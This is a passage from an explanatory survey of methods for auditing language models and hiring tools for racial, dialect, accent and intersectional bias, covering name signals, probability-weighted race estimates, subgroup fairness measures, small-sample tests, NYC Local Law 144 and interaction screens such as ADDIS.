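A result above 1 means that the group appears more often in the subordinate role. In the invented example, the median is 1.2 because all three names pass at 44 of the 84 thresholds that any name passes. Using the median prevents an auditor from picking a convenient threshold, but it hides how much the ratio changes with the threshold and gives a lot of weight to names that mostly belong to other groups. Shieh and colleagues also plotted the ratio against the threshold, which is more informative.

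The classroom stories show why they crossed race with gender. Female characters in general were more often the star student than the struggling one, so an audit of gender alone would have found that the models favoured girls. The counts for common names, added up over all five models, show which girls:

| Name | Largest group | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White, 74.9% | 10,925 | 5,939 |
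| John | White, 88.0% | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Latino, 72.3% | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | Latino, 86.9% | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black, 73.4% | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | Black, 86.4% | 1,251 | 2 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern, 71.2% | 0 | 134 |

Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern men and women were subordinate by the median measure in 104 of 120 combinations of group, model and setting, compared with 1 of 30 for White men and women. The most extreme ratios were 1,308.6, for Latino male students in Claude 2.0's stories, and 352.2, for Asian women in its stories about work.

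The direction of these results is well supported, but the size of the largest ratios is not. In stories about work, the name Priya appeared 490 times as the subordinate character and never as the dominant one. That ratio is undefined unless the researcher adds a small number to the zero count, and its size then depends on the number added. PaLM 2 wrote all of the star students named Amari, so a high cut-off could have made one model's habit with one name look like a finding about Black girls. The method fails for Native American names because the models produced almost no names with a Native American share above 10%.

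The five models are now three years old, but the method still applies wherever a model invents people.

### Opposite results for one group

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models with both names and dialect between January and March 2026. Researchers and companies use such models to label texts, for example as toxic or professional. For the name test, Törnberg wrote 211 short biographies and changed only the name. He took frequent names from the voter records of six Southern states and kept those whose embeddings were much closer to phrases for one group, such as "Arab person", than to phrases for any other. This gives a strong signal, but it selects names that an embedding model already associates with the group, and typical members may have other names.

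The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about each person. All 19 models rated people with Black names more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. The advantage for Arab names was 7.6 points. On other questions, the models tended to rate people with minority names lower. For example, 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. Most of the differences were small, and only 116 of 2,964 tests were significant after correction for multiple testing.

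For the test of dialect, Törnberg wrote 35 texts in both Standard American English and AAVE, with the same content. The gaps were much larger:

| Question about the text or its writer | AAVE minus standard English, mean of 19 models | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 19 |
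| Toxic | +0.091 | 18 |

The figures are differences in the proportion of "yes" answers, so −0.774 means the models called the AAVE version professional 77 percentage points less often. An auditor who tested hiring with names would conclude that these models slightly favour Black applicants, but one who used dialect would conclude that the models heavily penalise them.

Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against discrimination by name, because it is well known and easy to check, but not against discrimination by dialect. That would explain the reversal, but he did not test it. The two experiments also used different documents (biographies and dialect texts), and a name changes only a word or two while dialect changes most sentences. The question about professional tone is partly about formality, and many employers would answer it as the models did. Törnberg replies that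 AAVE follows grammatical rules as consistently as standard English does, so nothing in the language itself justifies the penalty. The hireability result is harder to dismiss because it concerns the decision an applicant would care about.

Signals often disagree about the direction of a gap. Tonneau and colleagues compared them in nine combinations of model and task. In eight, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An audit using a single signal would contradict the direction found by most signals 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority may be wrong, so these percentages measure disagreement, not error. The models' answers were also much more alike for Black and White users with the same type of signal (a correlation of about 0.98) than for the same group with different signals (0.66). Tonneau and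 colleagues recommend using several signals that occur in real use and reporting each result separately, because averaging opposite gaps could suggest equal treatment.

### What dialect and accent add

Dialect audits adapt the matched-guise experiment from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge recordings of the same message in different varieties of a language. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to pairs of tweets with the same meaning in AAVE and standard English. The models rated the writers' traits from either one tweet at a time or both versions together, and they showed more bias when they saw both. An audit that scores applicants one by one could therefore underestimate the bias of a tool that ranks them against each other.

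Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, studied how models continue a text. Six models of 14 to 70 billion parameters preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. A writing assistant that behaves this way would change its users' language without judging their character.

A dialect gap is hard to attribute to race because AAVE differs from standard English in social prestige as well as in its association with Black speakers, and rewriting a request in AAVE also changes how complex it is. In Tonneau and colleagues' analysis, reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. Their comparison also lacked a White counterpart to AAVE, since a dialect such as Southern White English would introduce differences in region and class.

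Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tried to separate race from prestige by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the two American varieties. Most speakers of both Nigerian varieties are Black, so a penalty for Pidgin alone would suggest an effect of prestige rather than race. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that ten models judged 260 sets of equivalent sentences as if choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and that they associated the varieties with different stereotypes.

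A speaker's accent can also affect how models that accept speech respond, but the evidence is more mixed than for written AAVE. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared advice given to speakers with six accents. LFM2-Audio's advice scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness when the speaker had a Southern British accent than when the speaker had an Eastern European one, while the largest difference for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14 points. When an automated judge picked the best and worst answers, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a version of the speech model Voxtral answered between 78.75% and 80.50% of English questions correctly, whether the speaker was American, British or Indian, male or female. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by up to 5.25 percentage points.

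The task may explain part of the difference, because a multiple-choice question gives a model little opportunity to express a stereotype. *VIBE* (2026), which used recordings of real speakers, found the most accent bias when models gave advice and the least when they reviewed candidates. The models' ranking was similar on a second set of recordings with other accents and sentences (rank correlation 0.76), so the differences between models are probably not due to the choice of speakers.

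### Inferring the race of real people

Gautam and colleagues make the most thorough case against using names to stand for groups. Many names are weak evidence of race or gender, and both common ways of handling them distort the results. If a tool labels everyone called Miaoran as female because 60% of them are, it misclassifies the other 40%. Leaving such names out changes who is in the study. Gautam and colleagues also cite a comparison of classifiers' labels with self-reports from nearly 20,000 social science authors. The classifiers mislabelled 55% to 75% of those who identified as Filipino, Black or Middle Eastern, but fewer than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. Gautam and colleagues conclude that researchers should never infer a real person's identity from a name.

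In defence of name-based tests, deployed systems often receive a name and little else about a person's background. A hiring tool gets it from the résumé, and a chatbot may store it in memory, as in the case Eloundou and colleagues studied. If the tool rejects Jamal and accepts John, Jamal loses the interview whatever his race. Gautam and colleagues partly agree. They do not object to studying what models associate with names, but they call tests with invented people only "marginally acceptable" because such tests still reinforce the idea that names reveal identity. Auditors can answer much of the criticism by reporting the result as a gap between names that readers associate with different groups, without extending it to everyone in those groups.

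That reply doesn't cover audits of real users, where the auditor needs to know how a group fares and has no record of who belongs to it. LinkedIn's system, which Osoba and colleagues describe, combines the two clues it has, surname and location, as follows:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are White, and a postcode is home to 3 in 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in 10,000 White Americans. A member with that surname and postcode then has a probability of 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%, of being Black. The system never assigns this member to a group. It counts the member's outcome with a weight of 0.75 in the Black average and 0.25 in the White one:

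average for group j = Σ pᵢⱼ yᵢ / Σ pᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that member i belongs to group j, and yᵢ is the member's outcome.

The privacy rules prevent any team from seeing a member's identity, estimated race and outcome together. One team calculates the probabilities, and the product team encrypts the outcomes. The first team can then multiply the encrypted outcomes by the probabilities and add them up without reading them. The product team decrypts only the group totals, and the system deletes the individual estimates. For the few members who have reported their race, the system replaces about 5% of the answers with another category chosen at random, so that nobody can be sure of any one person's answer. When Osoba and colleagues tested a model that recommends items to members, they found no significant difference in quality among six racial groups.

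They warn that errors in the estimates can carry over into the measured gap. An invented example shows the direction of the effect. In it, 100 people have surnames and locations that give an 80% probability of being Black, another 100 have a 20% probability, and everyone who is not Black is White. The probabilities are accurate, so the first set contains 80 Black and 20 White people, and the second contains 20 Black and 80 White people. The table compares two tools. One selects 40% of Black people and 60% of White people, regardless of surname or location. The other selects 40% of the first set and 60% of the second, regardless of race.

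| What the tool reacts to | True gap | Gap if everyone gets their likelier race | Gap with probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race itself | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |
| Surname and location | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |

Probability weights measure a racial gap correctly when race affects the outcome only through surname and location. They understate the gap when the tool picks up race from something else, such as a photograph or the name of a historically Black college. Assigning everyone to their most likely race can err in either direction. A finding of no significant difference is weaker evidence with estimated race than with self-reported race, because a real gap may have shrunk until it was too small to detect. LinkedIn can check its probabilities only against the few members who reported their race, and those members may differ from the rest.

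## Testing combinations of attributes when groups are many and small

An audit can have well-chosen groups and clear signals and still miss a large gap if it checks one attribute at a time. Suppose a hiring tool screens 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of two races and two genders, and selects these numbers:

| | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
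| White | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both races | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

Selection rates are equal when race and gender are checked separately. But the tool selects 30% of Black women and 70% of Black men, a ratio of 0.43, which is far below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio for white men compared with white women is the same.

### Fairness gerrymandering

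In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their example is a classifier that accepts all Black men and all white women, and nobody else. Such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised results for each attribute but left substantial gaps between combinations.

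Kearns and colleagues require that, for every group g,

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ

where α is the group's share of the population, β is the difference between the group's selection rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. For Black women in the example, the product is 0.25 × |0.30 − 0.50| = 0.05, while for women as a whole it is 0.5 × 0 = 0. A second version of the rule compares false positive rates instead, such as how often a classifier wrongly labels people as likely to reoffend.

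The rule cannot cover every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the rule to groups that can be defined simply from protected attributes, such as people who are Black and female, or people whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold.

There are still too many groups to check one by one, so they turn the search into a prediction problem, in which the auditor tries to predict the tool's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the example, someone who knows only an applicant's race, or only their gender, can predict no better than a coin toss. The rule "rejects Black women, selects everyone else" matches 240 of the 400 decisions, or 60%. When half of all applicants succeed, any rule that is right more than half the time identifies a group with an unusual selection rate.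 An auditor can therefore use an ordinary learning algorithm to find such a rule, and the rule describes the group.

Kearns and colleagues proved, under the standard complexity assumptions of the time, that no efficient algorithm can do this in every case, but ordinary algorithms often succeed on real data. They tried the method on records of 1,994 US communities, with 18 protected attributes, mostly about race. One algorithm learned to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime, while a second searched for the subgroup with the worst weighted gap in false positives. The first was then penalized for that gap, and the cycle repeated thousands of times. The resulting classifiers ranged from 12% error with a weighted gap of 0.025 to 21% error with no gap. Always predicting "low crime" would have given about 30% error. A weighted gap of 0.025 could mean, for example, a false positive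 rate 25 points from the average for a set of low-crime communities that makes up a tenth of the data. All these figures come from the training data, so they don't show how fair the classifiers would be on new communities.

### The case against weighting by size

The weight α makes the rule lenient towards small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a tool could reject every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of applicants and still pass, because the product cannot exceed the group's share.

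Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, add that weighting by group size can discourage companies from collecting more data on small groups. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a certain group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the accuracy gap multiplied by the group's share is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is within the tolerance. If the company doubles the group's share, the result rises to 0.014 and the same model fails.

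Kearns and colleagues included the weight because rates for small groups are unreliable, and the weight lets them prove that results on a large enough sample will hold in the population. An ethical argument for the weight is that reducing unfairness to a large group helps more people. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this argument but reject the weight because intersectional analysis is meant to protect minorities.

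### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues propose a measure without the weight. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of intersectional groups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups. Perfect equality gives 0, the four-fifths threshold corresponds to ln(1 / 0.8) = 0.22, and the hiring tool scores ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85.

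The measure covers unfavourable outcomes as well as favourable ones, which can make it much stricter than the four-fifths rule. If a tool accepts 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's, so ε is ln 5, or 1.61.

Foulds and colleagues prove that a system that is fair to this degree for full combinations is at least as fair for each attribute separately. The rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it must lie between the highest and the lowest of them. The reverse doesn't hold, as the hiring example shows. Single-attribute rates can even point the wrong way. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with invented university admissions, adapted from a well-known set of medical data:

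| | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race, but gender B has the higher rate overall because most applicants of gender B belong to the race with the higher admission rate. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. ε is 0.23 for gender, 0.87 for race and 1.51 for combinations of the two.

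Differential fairness ignores qualifications. Foulds and colleagues argue that differences in measured merit often result from poverty and discrimination, so a fair system should not simply reproduce them. When a difference in outcomes between groups has a legitimate explanation, such as which department students applied to, they offer a version that compares groups within each department.

Ratios are also unreliable when groups are small. If a tool selects nobody from a group of four, the ratio to any other group is zero and ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to each count. Adding 1 changes "0 of 4" to "1 of 6", or 17%, but then the result depends partly on the constant. It can also depend on whether the auditor counts decisions or averages the model's predicted probabilities. On US census data, Foulds and colleagues trained one classifier normally and another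 with a penalty for exceeding the four-fifths level. The penalty lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 82.3%. It cut ε from 1.65 to 0.38 when measured by probabilities, but only from 2.12 to 1.68 when measured by the yes-or-no decisions that would affect people.

### How groups multiply and samples shrink

With p attributes of K values each, there are K^p full combinations. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024, or 59,048 groups if the auditor also counts partial combinations such as "women" and "disabled women". Real attributes often have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues consider a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

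2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups

That leaves out age. An employer with 10,000 applicants would have fewer than four people per group on average, and many groups would be empty.

Most fairness measures use a point estimate, a single figure such as "50% selected" with no margin of error. These figures are very unreliable for tiny groups. A perfectly fair tool that selects each applicant with a probability of one half has a 1 in 16 chance of selecting nobody from a group of four. Among 2,592 such groups, about 162 would have a selection rate of 0% and about 162 a rate of 100%. An auditor who compared the extremes would report the worst possible discrimination.

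Significance tests help, but they need a correction for the number of groups. At the usual 5% level, 2,592 tests of a fair tool would produce about 130 false alarms. The simple Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests. Each group's p-value then has to fall below about 0.00002, which would hardly ever happen with a group of four.

Auditors who write prompts about invented people can avoid part of this problem by writing more prompts. But the number of prompts needed grows with the number of combinations, and results from a thousand prompts built on one template are weak evidence of how the model would respond to another template. In audits of real applicants or users, the auditor usually can't control the size of a group.

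### Testing whether each group is treated well enough

Himmelreich and colleagues set three requirements for a sound measure:

- *Minimal justice*: the standard must not be lower for disadvantaged groups. Weighting by size fails this.
- *Consistent conceptualisation*: the measure must apply one idea of fairness to everyone. They criticise an earlier proposal that calls a system fair as long as few people are likely to suffer severe discrimination.
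- *Incentive compatibility*: nobody should be able to improve the score by collecting less data or by making predictions they know to be wrong.

Their own proposal drops the comparison between groups and asks whether the system works well enough for each one. The auditor chooses a minimum standard c, such as 70% accuracy, and calculates an interval for each group:

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

where m is the accuracy for the group and n its size. The "optimist" presumes that the system is fair and fails it only if some group's whole interval lies below c. The "pessimist" presumes the opposite and passes the system only if every group's whole interval lies above c. With c at 70%, four possible groups would come out as follows:

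| Group size | Accuracy | Interval | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 42% to 78% | Pass | Fail |
| 200 | 60% | 54% to 66% | Fail | Fail |
| 20 | 80% | 65% to 95% | Pass | Fail |
| 200 | 80% | 75% to 85% | Pass | Pass |

The two tests give different results for both groups of 20, which are too small for the data to be conclusive. The choice of test affects who is disadvantaged by missing data. Under the optimist's test, it is people in small groups, because a company can pass by knowing little about them. The pessimist's test gives the company a reason to collect more data, so it is better suited to high-stakes uses. Himmelreich and colleagues concede that the optimist's test may break their own rule on incentives. However, when they simulated data collection on standard fairness datasets, scores on both tests tended to improve as the data grew, partly because the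 models became more accurate.

The formula fails for the smallest groups. If a group has one member and the model is right about that person, m is 1 and the margin of error is zero, so the pessimist passes the group based on a single case.

A minimum standard also allows inequality above it. Given enough data, a model with 99% accuracy for white men and 75% for Black women would pass a 70% minimum. That may be acceptable for a translation tool, but it is harder to defend in hiring, where applicants compete for the same jobs. An auditor who wants to detect discrimination still needs to test for a gap between groups.

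### Adapting the test to the size of the group

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, provide one. They compare a group's selection rate with that of everyone else, and choose the method by counting the selected and rejected people on each side. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a standard confidence interval:

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

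In the hiring example, the tool selected 30 of 100 Black women and 170 of the other 300 applicants, so the four counts are 30, 70, 170 and 130. The rates are 30% and 56.7%, and the gap is −26.7 points. The square root is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.567 × 0.433 / 300) = 0.054

and the margin is 1.96 × 0.054, or 10.6 points. The 95% interval runs from −37.3 to −16.1 points. It excludes zero, so the auditor can reject equal treatment.

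If any count is below 30, they switch to a Bayesian method. It starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates those plausibilities with the observed counts, and draws thousands of random pairs of rates from the updated distribution. The interval covers the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates in each pair. Suppose the tool had screened a tenth as many people and selected 3 of 10 Black women and 17 of the other 30 applicants. The rates are the same as before, but the interval now runs from roughly −50 to +10 points. Because it includes zero, the auditor cannot rule out equal treatment.

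Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how extreme a small group's results must be for a test to detect a disparity. If a system rejects half of all applicants, a test can detect a disparity in a group of 10 only if at least 9 are rejected. If the system rejects 90% of applicants, a group must have at least 35 members for a test to detect a disparity, even if all of them are rejected. Auditors can use these limits before collecting data to decide which combinations are worth testing and which to merge.

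They compared their method with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 points, using the COMPAS data and US census data. They randomly split each dataset into training and testing parts 20 times. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed rule found discrimination in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result in all 20. In the census data, the fixed rule missed one large group's gap because the gap was under 10 points. No single cut-off on the size-weighted score of Kearns and colleagues separated the groups with significant gaps from the rest.

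Even a trivial gap is significant on this test when the group is very large, so auditors should also report the size of the gap. A result that is not significant may only mean that the group was too small for the test to detect a gap. Ferrara (2026) calls this range of group sizes the "no-power zone" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. He also warns that a gap in raw selection rates may reflect a legitimate factor such as education. That warning applies mainly to data on real people, since counterfactual prompts keep the qualifications the same.

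### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires some employers to test combinations. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that rely heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary. The city's rules require an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any category. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of people in the category who score above the median. The hiring tool in the example would have ratios of 1.00 for each sex and each race, but 0.43 for Black women and white men. The law sets no minimum ratio, so publishing that figure would not by itself stop the employer from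 using the tool.

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the number of people and their selection rate. This threshold is a poor guide to reliability, which depends on the number of people, not their share. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, a category of just under 2% has almost 2,000 people, enough to estimate a selection rate to within about 2 percentage points. In a pool of 500, a category of exactly 2% has only 10 people, but the auditor must still report its ratio. The rules don't require confidence intervals, so a reader may not notice that the ratio for those 10 people is almost useless.

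Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Evidence from résumé scoring

Jiafu An and colleagues tested combinations directly in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned race and gender. Among candidates with similar qualifications, women received higher scores and Black men lower ones. At a given cut-off score, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

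An audit of race alone would have averaged the higher scores of Black women with the lower scores of Black men, and might have found little bias. Gao and colleagues found that newer models treat Black names equally or slightly better, but for the same reason, this may not be true for Black men.

### WinoIdentity

*Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) covers many more attributes with WinoIdentity, a test developed at Apple. The test starts with 1,575 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The physician saw the nurse and called her to do the CPR". The model must identify which occupation the pronoun refers to. The test then adds one of 25 descriptions, such as "young", "poor" or "transgender", to one or both occupations. Combining these descriptions with "he" and "she" forms produces 50 intersectional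 groups. Including the unaltered sentences, there are 245,700 prompts.

They measured confidence as the probability the model assigns to the correct occupation minus the probability it assigns to the other one. For each attribute, they reported the difference in average confidence between the groups with the highest and lowest averages. The table shows results for two of the five models on sentences where the grammar determines the answer.

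| Description added to the correct occupation | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (gender only) | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Religion | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Race | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Body type | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Testing Llama 3 for gender bias alone would have shown a small gap and missed one more than five times as large between groups defined by both gender and wealth. Adding a second attribute also made some gender stereotypes worse. When the correct answer was "mechanic" and the pronoun was female, Mistral's average confidence was −0.07, so it slightly favoured the wrong occupation. Average confidence was −0.11 when the sentence described the mechanic as transgender and −0.24 when it described her as gay.

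Other results suggest that bias is only part of the explanation. Confidence fell whenever a description was added to the correct occupation, even "White" or "cisgender", and for several attributes this drop was larger than the differences between groups. Arif Khan and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised familiar sentences and could not reason well about altered ones. Pythia, the weakest model, had the smallest gaps because its confidence was low for every group. Chance alone also tends to make the gap between the highest and lowest groups larger for race, which has eight groups, than for age, which has four. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are more useful as a guide to method than as a description of current systems.

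### When a model mostly declines to answer

Models that avoid stereotypes can leave an auditor with too little data, even when there are many questions. The multiple-choice questions in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* came from an established test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Some describe two people and ask, for example, who stole something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is "unknown", and the six models usually chose it, but the measures of subgroup fairness depend on the remaining answers. If a model answers "unknown" to 980 of 1,000 questions, the auditor has only 20 answers to divide among all the combinations, and one or two answers can create or remove a gap between them.

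Questions with enough information gave clearer results, but they differed between the two sets. The models were more accurate on race and socio-economic status when the correct answer fitted a stereotype, whereas five of the six were more accurate on race and gender when the correct answer went against a stereotype. Earlier studies with these questions had also found no consistent intersectional pattern. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model that does well on one pair of attributes will do well on another. The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated, and none of the six was consistently both fair and reliable.

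### Errors that appear only when two words change

In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) looked for bias that single-attribute tests would miss. Their program replaces words linked to two attributes in an existing text and checks that the grammatical structure is unchanged. It then compares the model's answer to the altered text with its answers to the original and to versions in which only one of the two words changes.

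In one example, GPT-3.5 had to classify a film review as positive or negative. The review mentioned "people" and "British moviegoers". GPT-3.5 called the original negative, and still did when "trans women" replaced "people" or when "Pakistani" replaced "British". With both changes, it called the review positive.

Across 18 models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and BERT, 14.61% of the texts with two changes produced a different answer. In 16.62% of those cases, neither change had any effect alone. Tests of single attributes would therefore catch most of these errors but miss about 24 for every 1,000 texts with two changes.

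The program counts every changed answer as bias, whichever group it favours, which probably overstates the problem. Some replacements change the meaning of the text as well as a person's identity. For example, one replacement changed a review's description of a cartoon with cats from "so funny and cute" to "so funny and manly", which is an odd way to describe the film. The hidden errors are also hard to interpret because the model must choose between fixed labels. Two small shifts that each leave the label unchanged can change it together, even if their combined effect is only the sum of their separate effects.

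## Telling an interaction from two biases added together

Any gap between intersectional groups may be only the sum of separate effects, and the same is true of HINTER's hidden errors. The table shows the selection rates of two invented hiring tools, with equal numbers of applicants in each group.

| Group | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 60% |
| White women | 50% | 60% |
| Black men | 40% | 60% |
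| Black women | 30% | 30% |

Two tools each select Black women half as often as white men. Tool A takes 10 points off for women and 20 points off for Black applicants, so Black women lose 30. Tool B treats white women and Black men the same as white men and penalises only Black women. An auditor who reports the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest gets 0.5 for both tools.

### The additive prediction and the interaction

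The additive prediction for an intersectional group is the result to expect if each attribute has its own effect and the effects simply add. With white men as the reference group, the prediction for Black women is

white men + (white women − white men) + (Black men − white men)

which simplifies to

white women + Black men − white men

This gives 50 + 40 − 60 = 30% for Tool A and 60 + 60 − 60 = 60% for Tool B. The interaction is the gap between the actual result and this prediction:

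interaction = actual result − additive prediction

It is 0 for Tool A and −30 points for Tool B.

Some researchers measure each effect from the overall average instead of from a reference group. The prediction for Black women is the Black average plus the women's average minus the overall average. For Tool B this is 45 + 45 − 52.5 = 37.5%, and the interaction is −7.5 points, a quarter of the earlier figure. The low rate for Black women lowers all three averages, which hides part of the effect. With two attributes of two values each and groups of equal size, the two methods always give the same answer on whether there is an interaction, but an auditor who reports its size must say which method they used.

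Interactions also take more data to measure than single effects. The first formula combines the rates of four groups, each with its own sampling error. With four equal groups, the interaction's standard error is about twice that of the average gap between women and men, so measuring it with the same precision takes about four times as many applicants.

### Why "worse than each part" is a poor test

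Many audits call a bias intersectional if the combined group fares worse than people with either attribute alone. Tool A passes that test without any interaction, because 30% is below both 40% and 50%. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show that the rule also fails when an audit records several outcomes at once. In their example, a model attributes anxiety and depression to people described in a prompt. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. If the effects simply add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on the first scale and 4 points higher on the second. Her distance from the Hindu man is

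√(3² + 4²) = 5

which is more than 3 and more than 4. The rule would report an intersectional bias against Muslim women, although the model has done nothing to them beyond what it does to women and to Muslims.

The rule can also miss a real interaction. Suppose "Muslim" instead lowers the anxiety rating by 4 points. The additive prediction for a Muslim woman is then 3 − 4 = −1. If the model rates her at −2.5, the interaction is 1.5 points. The rule does not detect it because she is still closer to the reference than a Muslim man, who is at −4.

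The angle between the two effects determines which mistake is possible. Call the effects u and v, with u at least as long as v. If they simply add, the combined group lies farther out than either part when |u + v| is greater than |u|. Squaring both sides and subtracting gives the condition

|v|² + 2 u · v > 0

When the effects have the same length L and the angle between them is θ, the dot product u · v is L² cos θ. The condition becomes cos θ > −½, or θ < 120°. Two equal effects less than 120° apart therefore always look intersectional under the rule, even when they only add. At wider angles they partly cancel, and the rule can miss a small interaction.

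An interaction's effect on distance also depends on its direction. In the original example, an extra 1.5 points in the direction of the combined effect would raise the Muslim woman's distance from 5 to 6.5, while the same 1.5 points at a right angle would raise it only to about 5.2. Yet an interaction at a right angle means that the model associates something with Muslim women that it associates with neither women nor Muslims, which is close to what people usually mean by an intersectional stereotype.

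Ordinary significance tests do not distinguish an interaction from two biases added together. A common one shuffles the identity labels among the people in the data many times and checks whether the real result is more extreme than the shuffled ones. Shuffling removes any interaction, but it also removes the separate effects of gender and religion. If a model treats women differently from men, or Muslims differently from non-Muslims, the real result can be more extreme than the shuffled ones even when there is no interaction.

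### Measuring the distance from the sum

Rahul and colleagues replace the rule with a procedure called the Additive Intersectional Screen, or ADDIS. They apply it to personas, which are invented people described in a prompt, and each persona receives scores on several traits. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts a persona's scores as a constant plus one effect for each of its attributes, with no terms for combinations.
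2. Subtract the predicted scores from the actual ones. The remainder is the persona's residual.
3. For each pair of attribute values, such as "Muslim" and "woman", average the residuals of all personas with both values. The length of this average is the pair's distance from its additive prediction.
4. Make 2,000 artificial datasets without interactions. In each, keep every persona's predicted scores, flip the sign of its residual at random, and repeat the first three steps.
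5. Express each pair's real distance as a number of standard deviations above its average, so that large and small groups are comparable.
6. Note the highest value that any pair reaches in each artificial dataset. Flag a real pair only if its value exceeds 95% of these maxima.

The fourth step is the main improvement on shuffling. An interaction pushes the residuals of all Muslim women in the same direction. The random flips reverse about half of these residuals, so they cancel. The separate effects of "Muslim" and "woman" remain because they are in the predicted scores, which the flips do not change. The last step accounts for the number of tests, so the chance of one or more false flags should be about 5% even with hundreds of pairs.

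The regression includes every attribute, not only the two in the pair. If the Muslim women in the data were poorer than average, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction in a regression on religion and gender alone.

### Tests on data with a known answer

Nobody knows which interactions a real model has, so Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets whose interactions they controlled. They started from the real answers of three small models and kept the effect of each attribute but removed the interactions, so any interaction a method flagged was a false positive. They then planted interactions of a known size and counted how many each method found.

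| Method | False flags per dataset, nothing planted | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
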